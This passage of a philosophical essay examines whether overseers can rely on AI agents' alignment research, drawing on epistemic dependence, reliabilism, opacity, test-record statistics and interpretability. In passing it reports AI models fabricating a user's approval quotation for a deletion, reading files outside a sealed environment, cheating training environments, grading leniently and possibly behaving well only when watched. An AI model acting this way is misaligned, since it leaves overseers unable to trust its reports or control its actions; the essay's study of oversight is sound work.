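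The regress could stop in several places. It stops for the chemist when she sees what happens in the flask, but alignment researchers have no safe equivalent. It could also stop at trust that needs no argument. Wittgenstein thought that every inquiry takes some things for granted, like the hinges on which a door turns, and most people trust their own memory in roughly this way. But a specific reason for doubt ends such trust, and evidence from the doubted source cannot then remove the doubt.

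There are specific reasons to doubt what AI agents say. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a case where a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation of that approval which the user had never written. Anthropic's monitoring found workarounds of this sort in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but an overseer who has read about this case can hardly take an agent's word for granted.

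Heidari and Mohseni stop the regress at people who understand the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests that it could stop elsewhere. People can evaluate an agent's output or the process behind it. To evaluate the process, they study how the agent behaves on tasks where they can check its output well, and how that behaviour carries over to tasks where they can't. Carlsmith thinks this can be extremely powerful if they can rule out scheming, even without much insight into the model's workings. An overseer who relied on this method would understand something about the agents but perhaps very little about their report.

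So the regress shows only that people must understand either the result or whatever produced it, well enough that their confidence does not rest solely on an AI's word. That is less than Heidari and Mohseni need if they want people to understand each result. Ending the chain with a person also does not make it very reliable. Bowkis and colleagues expect hard-to-supervise research to contain systematic, undetected errors whether people or agents trained on human data do it. The reason to include Carla is that she may make different mistakes from the agents. Suppose, for illustration, that she and the agents each miss one serious flaw in ten. Only one flaw in a hundred gets past both if their misses are unrelated, but if they miss the same flaws, one in ten still gets through, as it would without Carla.

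### The regress at one developer

Before releasing the Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, Anthropic asked its predecessor, Mythos 5, to review the draft alignment assessment. Mythos 5 could search many of the company's internal discussions to check whether the draft represented them fairly. It called the draft "an accurate and unusually candid summary", with some reservations about what the draft left out. Anthropic describes the review as an experimental source of extra assurance. The assessment also relied on human experts, who read hundreds of transcripts, and on a much larger amount of model-assisted review.

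But outsiders caught some of the worrying behaviour. A partner company found Fable 5.1 reading files outside the sealed environment it was supposed to work in, which Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. When the partner searched its records, it found that Fable 5, the counterpart of the reviewing model, had used the same exploit earlier. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but a fault shared by the assessor's generation and the model under assessment is what one would fear from a chain of closely related models.

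Differences between model generations can also cause problems. Anthropic had tested some training environments against older, less capable models and so missed ways of cheating that a newer model could find. People noticed the problem by reading transcripts during training, and a later audit flagged around half of the computer-use environments. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. This bias would matter more if Mythos 5.1 graded its own successor.

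An AI's research on its successors also differs from most science in that a mistake can damage the means by which people would have discovered it. If Agent N is wrong about Agent N+1, the next assessment has a bad assessor, whereas a mistake about a catalyst leaves the next chemist with a bad catalyst. It is therefore worth putting more effort into understanding early in the chain than the risks of a single release would justify.

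### Four tasks under the two-part test

Heidari and Mohseni turn their principle into a two-part test for delegating any research task to AI. The first part, human understanding, allows a community to delegate a task only if its members can still independently understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and will keep the skills to do so. The second part, human direction, requires accountable people to judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends. Researchers have authority over the scientific process, while stakeholders, meaning human institutions and the communities the research affects, have authority over the research's goals, priorities and uses.

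Running an experiment is often the easiest task to delegate, but on this view that depends on which part of the method produces the understanding. AI can search for and screen the papers in a systematic review, because the understanding comes mainly from the synthesis. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the participants is the method, so an AI that took over would be doing different research. Running a fixed honesty test on a model thousands of times is like screening papers. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) work in roughly this kind of setting. They devise training methods and score them on benchmarks for familiar failures such as deception, under rules that forbid, for example, copying good behaviour from a stronger model. An open-ended search for new kinds of misbehaviour is closer to ethnography, because what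 the agent finds depends so much on where it chooses to look.

Agents may also fix errors in an experiment, but Heidari and Mohseni distinguish routine bugs from errors that change the result. If an agent repaired the scoring program and the measured rate of lying fell from 5% to 1%, a person would have to understand what had been wrong and why the repair was correct.

AI may propose and criticise metrics, but researchers should adopt one only when they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits the problem. This matters a great deal in alignment, where metrics are stand-ins for the properties researchers care about. For example, an honesty test that counts false statements would give a perfect score to a model that kept quiet about a fault it knew of. Researchers also face judgements that more data will not settle. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more willing than recent Claude models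 to assert things it knew to be false when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low, and someone has to decide how much that should count against a model's honesty.

Heidari and Mohseni are strictest about interpretation. They say that researchers should make the final judgement on what a result means, that a named person should answer for each conclusion, and that it is good practice for researchers to form their own interpretation before asking an AI for alternatives. If AI does the interpreting, they say, the community has testimony but no understanding. In the running case, this rules out taking the agents' word that their tests were varied enough and similar enough to ordinary use. Ben's reruns would not be enough, because he could confirm every number and still be unable to defend that claim. Colleagues cannot see whether a researcher formed an interpretation before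 consulting AI, so Heidari and Mohseni would have them check whether the researcher can defend it without AI.

Both parts of the test apply to the decision to release a model, though it is not one of their research phases. Somebody outside the team should be able to contest the safety assessment, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. METR did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion, a verdict a reviewer can reach without showing that the conclusion is false. The part about direction is more awkward for developers. If affected communities have authority over the uses of research, a company that decides on a release alone fails this part, however well its staff understand the model. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that their recommendations don't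 bind AI companies as they might bind a scientific community.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, apply a similar view to AI companies and call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm overseers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

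Calling approval without understanding "meaningless" is too strong. A manager who approves code she has not understood still takes responsibility for it, and she may have good evidence that AI agents seldom make mistakes in such code. But her approval is not an additional check on the code, and a company that counts it as one will overestimate how many checks it has.

### The cost of waiting

Understanding takes time, so if AI could cure a disease years sooner, insisting on human-led research would let people die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework governs only which results scientists may record as understood, and leaves people free to use results that are not. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. Heidari and Mohseni add that people who deploy what nobody understands lose some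 of their ability to foresee and correct the consequences, and that in the extreme case humanity's survival requires being able to rebuild or replace the systems it depends on. They admit that some of the harm from delay remains.

Their reply holds for lithium because clinical trials can show that a drug works before anyone can explain why. Alignment has no comparable trial for the behaviour that matters most, so using a result before anyone can explain it is much riskier there.

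In alignment, delay could also make the next model less safe than it would have been with more delegation, if a company's capabilities research runs at the speed of its agents while its alignment research waits for Carla to understand the results. Slower safety research protects people only if the company delays the release until that research is done. This is a reason to require human understanding for decisions about releasing a model or handing it further research, and to let agents do much of the work in between without waiting for it.

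### AI systems as colleagues

If understanding can be spread across a community, perhaps AI systems could be members of it, and their understanding would count. Heidari and Mohseni answer that this still would not be human understanding, which is what their principle is about. On its own, this answer seems to settle the question by definition, but they also argue that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it. That isn't true in general, because a doctor's understanding serves her patient. It does so, however, because she is on his side and he has some way of telling that she is. The alignment researchers can't assume that an AI colleague is on anyone's side, because that is what they were trying to find out.

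They also say that present AI systems cannot answer for their claims as members of the community do, because the community cannot sanction them and they stake no reputation on being right. They do not rule out that this could change. They accept that if alignment were verifiably solved, the instrumental reason would weigh less, though the other two would weigh the same. This concession is sensible for general science, but in alignment research nobody can use it until the work is done. A developer who admitted the agents as colleagues in order to certify that alignment was solved would be relying on the agents' own word that they can be trusted, which is the circularity in Reid's example of the honest man.

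### When speed matters more

Heidari and Mohseni concede that some emergencies justify research without human understanding, in which AI does both the investigation and the interpretation. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the stakeholders or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically to suspend the requirement for understanding, the suspension must be disclosed, and understanding the results must be a priority afterward. Humans must still direct the research throughout.

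This seems about right for a pandemic. In alignment, the condition about stakes would exclude almost nothing, since developers and their critics already describe the stakes as exceptional, and a company that fears a rival can repeatedly claim urgency. Most of the restraint would have to come from the democratic decision, but no such procedure governs how AI companies assess their models. Later understanding is also less dependable than in medicine. A health authority can withdraw a vaccine while scientists work out what went wrong. If people release a model based on a report they did not understand, that model may be helping to write the later explanation and could interfere with it.

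## The view that reliable or accountable sources are enough

For Heidari and Mohseni, an official may sign a release she does not understand, as long as other people understand it and can make themselves heard. Under a less demanding rival view, she may rely on any source with a good enough record, or on a person who will answer for the result, even if nobody can explain why the result is true. On this view Ana, who has been told only the agents' conclusion and that their record is good, may be in a good position to decide.

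### When deferring is more rational than thinking for oneself

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because life is too short. His argument that such beliefs can still be rational goes roughly like this:

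1. An expert, A, has good reasons to believe p, because A has carried out the inquiry that p calls for.
2. A layperson, B, has not carried out that inquiry. B may be unable to do so, and may not even be able to follow A's reasons or see why they are good ones.
3. B does have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons.
4. If that were not enough to make B's belief in p rational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society came to know more.
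5. That is absurd, so B can rationally believe p on A's authority.
6. If B tried to settle the matter alone, B would be relying on a cruder inquiry than A's.
7. So, in matters where A is an expert, B is usually more rational to defer than to think for herself.

Much of this depends on the absurdity in step 4, and it is hard to deny. Someone determined to think for herself could become informed about one subject, or several if she was talented. If she tried to do it for everything, Hardwig says, she would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who doubts his diagnosis should ask another doctor, and should not read up on the disease and then diagnose himself. (Asking another doctor doesn't free him from depending on experts, of course. It only makes the chain longer.)

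B's reason for believing p is odd because it adds nothing to the case for p. A cardiologist's diagnosis does not become better supported when her patient learns that she examined his heart. Hardwig infers that a chain of people deferring to one another must end with someone who has the evidence. He was thinking of people, and later philosophers disagree about whether such a chain can end with an AI system.

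Hardwig gives laypeople few grounds for refusing to defer to an expert. They can object that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from others in the field. These objections matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and expose him, but a layperson has little else to go on. This is a serious difficulty for Ana. The honesty of AI systems is in question, so she has the kind of objection that Hardwig allows, and she can't dismiss it by deferring to the agents.

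Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, after a similar effort on the equipment. Five groups then searched millions of pictures to isolate 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Hardwig leaves readers with two options. They can say that a person can know something without having the evidence, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or they can say that only the community knows it.

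Still, a physicist puzzled by a number in that paper could have asked the colleague who produced it, but with some AI systems there is no such colleague to ask.

### Processes that nobody can survey

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two ways she can lack this knowledge. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because a computer generates and discards them too quickly, or she may have access but too little time to check them. A programmer who knows how a processor works can justify every step of a program that prints a greeting, but not every step of a large simulation.

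Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, treats ignorance of how an output was produced as a practical matter, in which people weigh the output's quality against the effort of examining how it was produced. It adds that human minds are often opaque to one another in the same way.

An AI agent's report is opaque to Ben partly because nobody could follow all the arithmetic inside the agents' networks, whatever their resources. It is also opaque because he hasn't read most of the transcripts, which he could do if the developer gave him several months. An overseer should ask how much of the opacity is unavoidable and how much she is accepting to save time.

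Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine, where a good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, as a lucky cup from a bad machine would not. On Durán and Formanek's version, called computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, even if nobody can follow all its steps.

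Goldman does not require the believer to have any reason to think the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, because scientists put a lot of work into testing their simulations and a theory of justification should explain why. Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability, which apply to the agents' work on honesty training as follows.

| Indicator | For a computer simulation | For the agents' honesty research |
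|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether the program solves its equations correctly, and whether its results match measurements | Whether the test code counts lies correctly, and whether test scores match what the model does in use |
| Robustness analysis | Whether differently built simulations give the same result | Whether differently designed tests give the same result |
| History of successes and failures | How the techniques have performed before | How often the agents have been right about earlier models |
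| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists accept the assumptions and expected a result in this range | Whether alignment researchers accept the assumptions and expected such a result |

Robustness analysis can show which parts of a result to believe. Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of populations linked by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model predicted 5–10% more infections. A health minister could reasonably have relied on the peak date and treated the number of infections more cautiously.

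Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation a stronger source of justification than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic. They make an exception for subjects like climate science, where validation data are scarce and experts have to provide more of the justification. Validation data are also scarce in alignment research, so the judgement of people who understand the field has to make up for the missing measurements. This is a problem for the view that reliability will make human understanding unnecessary.

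The indicators must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. The regress of checks on AI agents therefore returns, but in a milder form, because people have independent reason to trust some of the links, such as the mathematics behind a verification method.

### Trusting people and relying on machines

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, objects that reliability leaves out trust. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check. Many philosophers who study this dependence, following Hardwig, think it is acceptable only because scientists can trust one another and hold one another responsible. Trust here means more than reliance, because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Scientists trust their colleagues not to invent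 data and to make acceptable choices where the evidence doesn't settle what to do, such as how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real cases.

On this account, scientists can rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody does. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the people who designed it. But even the developers of a large neural network don't fully know what it has learned to respond to. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch that looks to people like a psychedelic jumble of colours. When the patch was added to a scene, image classifiers classified the scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it, and the reason is not entirely clear. A scientist who uses such a classifier depends on it much as she would on a colleague, but it can't be held responsible, and no person understands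 it well enough to take informed responsibility for it.

She agrees that computational reliabilism describes how scientists use opaque systems. But she objects that it reduces trust to reliance, and so does not explain how these systems fit into a community held together by responsibility.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that if opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust human scientists either. A neuroradiologist cannot observe everything in her own mind that leads her to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, and irrelevant features of a scan may influence her without her noticing. She can still point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record, and people reasonably trust her. Peters thinks developers can offer similar reasons for what an opaque system does. He would trust developers if their models are accurate and have passed tests by AI experts, and if they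 design the models with scientists, monitor and constrain them, and can supply understandable explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the model did.

The comparison with the neuroradiologist is a good one, but it slightly overstates the case for trusting AI agents. As Koskinen points out, scientists have established methods for preventing or detecting typical human errors. For instance, a doctor who expects a drug to work will tend to see improvement, so scientists don't tell her which patients got it. People have had much less time to learn how AI agents go wrong, and the agents change every few months.

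Peters also worries that Koskinen's view could let developers disown a system's errors on the grounds that the system is opaque. Koskinen answered that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making tools for which they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility. Peters thinks that responsibility comes in degrees and that developers are epistemically responsible too, because they choose the training data, tests and corrections.

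Whoever is right about the kind of responsibility, an overseer should be careful what she infers from it. A named executive who will lose her job if the report is wrong has a motive to look for mistakes, which makes the report more credible if looking harder would have uncovered them. If the report has a flaw that nobody at the company could have detected, Ana learns only whom to blame from the executive's signature. An accountable expert like Carla is different because she has also followed the argument in the report she vouches for, so Hardwig's chain ends with someone who has the evidence.

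### AlphaFold2 as a test case

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone to understand it. His counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure a protein's chain of amino acids folds into. No one knows a general principle for working out that structure from the chain. According to Ortmann, scientists can rely on such a system if researchers have established its reliability through compelling empirical tests in the relevant context. Scientists still have to trust other people, because they depend on those researchers being trustworthy and having done the tests adequately.

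The tests of AlphaFold2 were unusually good. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction contest asks research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the groups cannot look up the answers. The judges can score a prediction without knowing how the group produced it. In the fourteenth contest, AlphaFold2 scored above 90 out of 100 for most of the proteins, which is close to the accuracy of experiments.

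Zakharova (2025), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks what such a record justifies outside the contest. Laboratories had determined around 170,000 structures by 2020, while AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024, and nobody will ever check most of these. Zakharova doubts that the usual ways of verifying and validating a simulation can show that predictions are reliable for proteins for which there are neither measurements nor a theory. She also compares AlphaFold's users to a man who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins, but doesn't know on that basis that his own ticket will lose. Even so, she concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, because whatever principles it has learned can be part of what science knows even if no human can access them. *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, by contrast, argues that in medicine the opacity of AI systems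 undermines what doctors know when the stakes are high.

An overseer often does not need knowledge in this strict sense. The man with the lottery ticket can tell from the odds alone that it would be foolish to spend his winnings in advance. Ana needs a trustworthy estimate of how likely the report is to be wrong and some idea of what would happen if it were.

It is also unclear how far scientists rely on AlphaFold's record alone. Zakharova says that most of its users take the predicted structures at face value. But the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, in a post about research by Hill and Stein, reports that scientists also use AlphaFold2's predictions as starting estimates when they work out structures by experiment. Even scientists who take a structure at face value, for example to design a drug, then test the drug in the laboratory. Song (2026) similarly argues that AlphaFold's reliability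 comes from how its predictions are connected to other scientific products and communities, and not merely from how well they match the proteins.

So Ortmann seems right that scientists may rely on a system that nobody fully understands. But they could check its predictions against known answers before relying on it, and laboratory work is likely to expose bad predictions afterwards. People deciding whether to release a new AI model lack both of these checks.

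### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, also believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, but he thinks this justification is unlike any familiar kind.

People trust some instruments because a physical process connects the output to the thing being measured. In a Geiger counter, a particle of ionising radiation sets off a cascade of electrons whether or not the user knows any physics. Astronomers relied on telescopes long before anyone could properly explain how lenses work. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but no such process connects its output to the thing the output describes. People trust other instruments, such as simulations, because they know which mathematical principles the program applies and when those principles hold. Nobody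 can state the corresponding principles for a trained network.

Trust in experts works differently. A physicist may accept a theorem because the mathematician who proved it has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede argues that this is reasonable only because there is a proof to review. Even if a neural network has reasons for its output, people cannot check whether they are good, because the network is opaque. He expects a new kind of justification to come from observing networks and experimenting on them, and considers the existing methods promising but not yet robust.

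The argument about experts fits the systems Duede had in mind, which output a prediction or a classification. Today's AI agents also write arguments. Carla can assess an agent's argument much as she would assess a colleague's, and if it is sound, it doesn't matter much what went on inside the network. Koskinen should agree, since she says a scientific justification has to be public but need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. An agent can therefore serve as something like an expert as long as people like Carla can follow what it writes, though they must still worry about which transcripts it left out. If its arguments become too hard for anyone to follow, overseers have only its track record to judge it by.

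Duede gives two reasons not to rely on a network's test record alone. First, training can produce many networks that do equally well on the same tests but behave very differently in use. Second, unusual cases are far more common in many domains than a normal distribution would suggest, so a test set may include many of them and still miss most kinds.

### Rare but serious errors

In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had failed to convert a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer because the number was too big to fit. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it worked, without adequately checking that it suited Ariane 5's different flight path.

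Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, uses the accident to illustrate an objection by Humphreys. One failure after many successes hardly changes the success rate, so someone who judges reliability by frequency alone would have to keep calling the software reliable. Humphreys thought that a single "statistically insignificant but serious" error can justify withdrawing that judgement.

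Durán accepts that this is a real problem but replies that reliability depends on more than frequency. He has regrouped the indicators into three kinds: technical performance, the scientific concepts and methods built into an algorithm, and the debate and testing through which communities accept it. When a serious error occurs, he looks for an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. He proposes a remedy for each of these cases, and another for errors caused by bad luck.

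His remedy for bad luck is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been a fluke, and people can go on relying on the algorithm. This is sensible for a stray hardware fault, but it could be dangerously reassuring about an AI agent, because an agent that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking would behave well in every rerun.

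An indicator is inadequate if it holds only in some conditions. A face-recognition system that works on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Durán would suspend trust in it until the masks come off or somebody adapts the method. This rule is also good for overseers, but it is demanding because each new model changes the conditions. In the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, overseers would have to suspend their trust at every step until someone had shown that the old methods still worked.

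An indicator is incorrect if it should never have counted for much. Two researchers claimed about 95% accuracy for a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, though it reflected no theory of why people commit crimes. Durán says that anyone who has a better indicator must use it instead. An alignment researcher could say the same about a developer who reports a high score on an honesty test without explaining why the score should predict honesty.

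The hardest case is an indicator that is missing because nobody has thought of it. An American system for spotting misuse of prescription drugs flagged a woman whose pets' prescriptions were under her name. For such cases, Durán relies on debate among the people concerned, which can override the other indicators. For instance, her doctors could have checked her medical history. He calls this "a partial return to a human-centric epistemology". It again depends on people who understand enough to see that something has gone wrong, although the view that reliability is sufficient was supposed to make them unnecessary.

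Durán concedes that his conditions probably won't cover every serious error, and suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory can offer. An AI system helped identify an arthritis drug as a treatment for COVID-19, but the drug made some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. Durán is surely right that this is not a reason to stop relying on the system. But doctors could observe those side effects and change their prescriptions. Most of his remedies similarly apply once somebody has noticed an error and can still correct it. Ana may not get that chance if she releases a model that hides what it is doing.

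### What a clean record can establish

Suppose the agents' record contains no failures at all. How much this proves depends on its length. If an agent fails at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

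The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Strictly, the bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
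| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so an agent that fails once in 3,000 trials may have a failure rate as high as 1.6 in 1,000.

These numbers are manageable for small, checkable tasks. A developer could probably establish that agents make fewer than one error in a thousand when they copy figures from a log into a table. A person spending ten minutes on each trial would need about 250 working years to rule out an error rate of one in a million, so a program would have to do the checking. The developer would then have to know how often the program was wrong. Whether one in a thousand is good enough depends on how the developer uses the agents, because agents that perform a million such tasks a month could still make up to a thousand errors in that time.

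If a trial is a whole safety assessment, the agents would need 299 correct assessments in a row to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that their assessments are wrong less than 1% of the time. Ten in a row would be an impressive record, but the error rate could still be as high as about 26%. And if each assessment concerns a new generation of models, agents other than the current ones will have written most of the ten.

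### What counts as a trial

The calculation takes for granted that somebody can tell whether each trial was a failure. In the protein contest the laboratories' answers settle the matter. In an honesty test, a trial is "clean" if a grader, human or AI, saw no lie. If graders catch only a fraction d of the lies, the upper bound is no longer 3/n but

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If graders catch one lie in ten, 3,000 clean trials rule out only rates of lying above 1 in 100. The graders' detection rate is hard to estimate for the lies that matter most, because a model that deceives competently will get past them more often than a clumsy one. If the detection rate could be close to zero, a clean record of any length is compatible with frequent deception.

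Trials must also be independent, and 3,000 of them made by rewording 30 situations may be worth little more than 30.

Even with perfect graders and independent trials, the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. Suppose the tests left out 1% of the situations a model meets in use, and the model lies in a tenth of those. It then lies in about 1 in 1,000 situations overall (0.01 × 0.1), even if 3 million clean trials have shown that it almost never lies elsewhere. Another 3 million trials of the same sort would not reveal this. The problem is worse if the model can recognise tests, because the tests then leave out ordinary use, which makes up nearly all the situations it meets.

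Researchers can create something like the sealed answers of the protein contest by training some models to have particular hidden faults. They can then ask the agents to assess models without saying which are faulty, and count how many faults the agents miss. This tests the agents against known answers, so it would give Ana a much better reason to rely on them than a general reputation for good work. But people can plant only faults that they have thought of and know how to produce, and these may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves in a more capable model.

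Testing on more planted faults cannot show how well the record on them carries over to natural faults. The engineers of Ariane 5 were in a similar position with the software from Ariane 4. They could find out whether it suited the new rocket only by checking how it handled horizontal velocity and calculating how large that value would get, however many flights it had guided safely.

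## The view that explanations can restore understanding

The Ariane engineers could have checked their software by reading it, but nobody can check a neural network by reading the numbers inside it. If somebody could turn those numbers into an explanation people can follow, an overseer would not have to choose between waiting for Carla and trusting the agents' record. A good enough explanation might give Ana and Ben the understanding Carla has.

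Researchers have pursued this in two ways. Those in explainable AI mostly build simple accounts of particular outputs, often without looking inside the network. Those in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internals and try to find the steps that turn an input into an output.

### Explaining an output and explaining a mechanism

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) takes as its main example LIME, a widely used method in explainable AI. Suppose a network labels a picture "wolf". LIME makes many copies of the picture with different parts greyed out and has the network label each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The parts with the largest weights mattered most, and LIME shows the user those parts with everything else greyed out.

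LIME showed that a network that reliably told wolves from huskies was responding to snow, which happened to appear with the wolves in its training pictures. Its test score did not reveal this, and the network would have failed on pictures where the coincidence did not hold. A similar result would help an overseer judge the agents' honesty research. If it showed that the retrained model told the truth only when a prompt contained phrases typical of tests, she would know at once not to release the model.

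One example from mechanistic interpretability is the explanation of induction heads, which are components of language models. When a word appears for the second time in a text, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the same continuation more likely. After one mention of "Carla Ruiz", the next "Carla" raises the chance of "Ruiz". Because this explanation describes a mechanism, researchers can test it by disabling the head, which should make the model worse at repeating names.

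Unlike a clean test record, an explanation of the mechanism also applies to untested cases. If people could find what in the old model made it lie and show that retraining had removed it, they would not need to test the new model in every situation it might encounter.

### Whether opacity is the obstacle

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that people can learn a lot from a network they can't see into. She thinks the usual obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing in the world that it models.

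Her first example, which involves no AI, is a model of racial segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. It used two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. Each coin represents a resident who wants at least 30% of their neighbours to be of their own kind, and it moves to the nearest empty square if fewer are. The board ends up segregated, even though no resident needs most of their neighbours to be like them. People can learn from the model without following the path of a particular coin or knowing which programming language a computer version uses. But the model showed only how segregation could arise. People could not use it to understand why real cities were segregated until some twenty years later, when other researchers found limited evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

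Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another, called Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly poorly, and its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, not just patients' health. Deep Patient can point researchers to correlations worth studying, but it doesn't explain why patients fall ill.

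The third network predicted sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and orientation. But the network had also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. The network doesn't explain what causes sexual orientation, and a complete account of how it works internally would not have supplied the missing evidence about the cause.

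The agents that studied the honesty method are opaque, but on this view Carla doesn't need to understand them to learn from their report why the method works, as long as strong evidence connects what they found to how the model behaves in use.

Sullivan's argument helps much less with understanding the AI model under review. She distinguishes understanding a phenomenon from understanding the model that scientists use to study it, and she accepts that opacity can prevent understanding of the model. In alignment research, the phenomenon being studied is usually the AI model itself. An overseer who asks why a retrained copy of a model stopped lying is asking how a network works, and Sullivan agrees that opacity can make that kind of question hard to answer.

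Her claim may be too strong even for ordinary science. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) discusses a reply by the philosophers Räz and Beisbart, who think the claim holds only for a weak notion of understanding. Scientists who use AlphaFold2 may understand proteins better in the sense that they know many more structures and can see how these relate, but that doesn't mean they understand why proteins fold as they do. As the science writer Philip Ball put it, the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it".

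Räz and Beisbart argue for the stronger notion by contrasting Schelling's checkerboard with a neural network. Schelling chose the rules, and anyone can reason about what they will do, but nobody can state the rules of a trained network, as Duede also observed. Researchers also don't fully know why such networks work on new data at all. When researchers randomly shuffled the labels on a set of training pictures, networks could still learn them, evidently by memorising them. Yet given the right labels, the same kind of network learns patterns that hold for new pictures. If people can't say why a network succeeds, it may be succeeding for the wrong reasons, as the wolf detector did.

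Sullivan could answer that the snow is a case of link uncertainty, since the trouble lies in how the network's cues relate to actual wolves. Räz and Beisbart reply that people can see the trouble only after finding out which cues the network uses, which means understanding the network better. So the two problems can't be separated. They seem to be right, at least where someone, such as an overseer, needs to know why a prediction holds and when it will stop holding.

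Boge and Mosig suggest how much of the network she has to understand. People can find out what a network has learned without finding out how it stores or uses it. Particle physicists had trained a network to pick out interesting collisions and wanted to know whether it had learned to derive certain physical quantities from its data. Adding those quantities to the data hardly improved the network's performance, while removing all information about them ruined it. The network had evidently learned to use the quantities, though the physicists still did not know how.

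Carla could try the same with the honesty tests. She could remove every sign she can think of that a situation is a test, and see whether the retrained model starts to lie. If it does, she knows it was relying on those signs and can reject the report without looking at the model's internal connections. If it doesn't, she has learned less, because the model may be using a sign she didn't think of.

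### Rationalisations and idealisations

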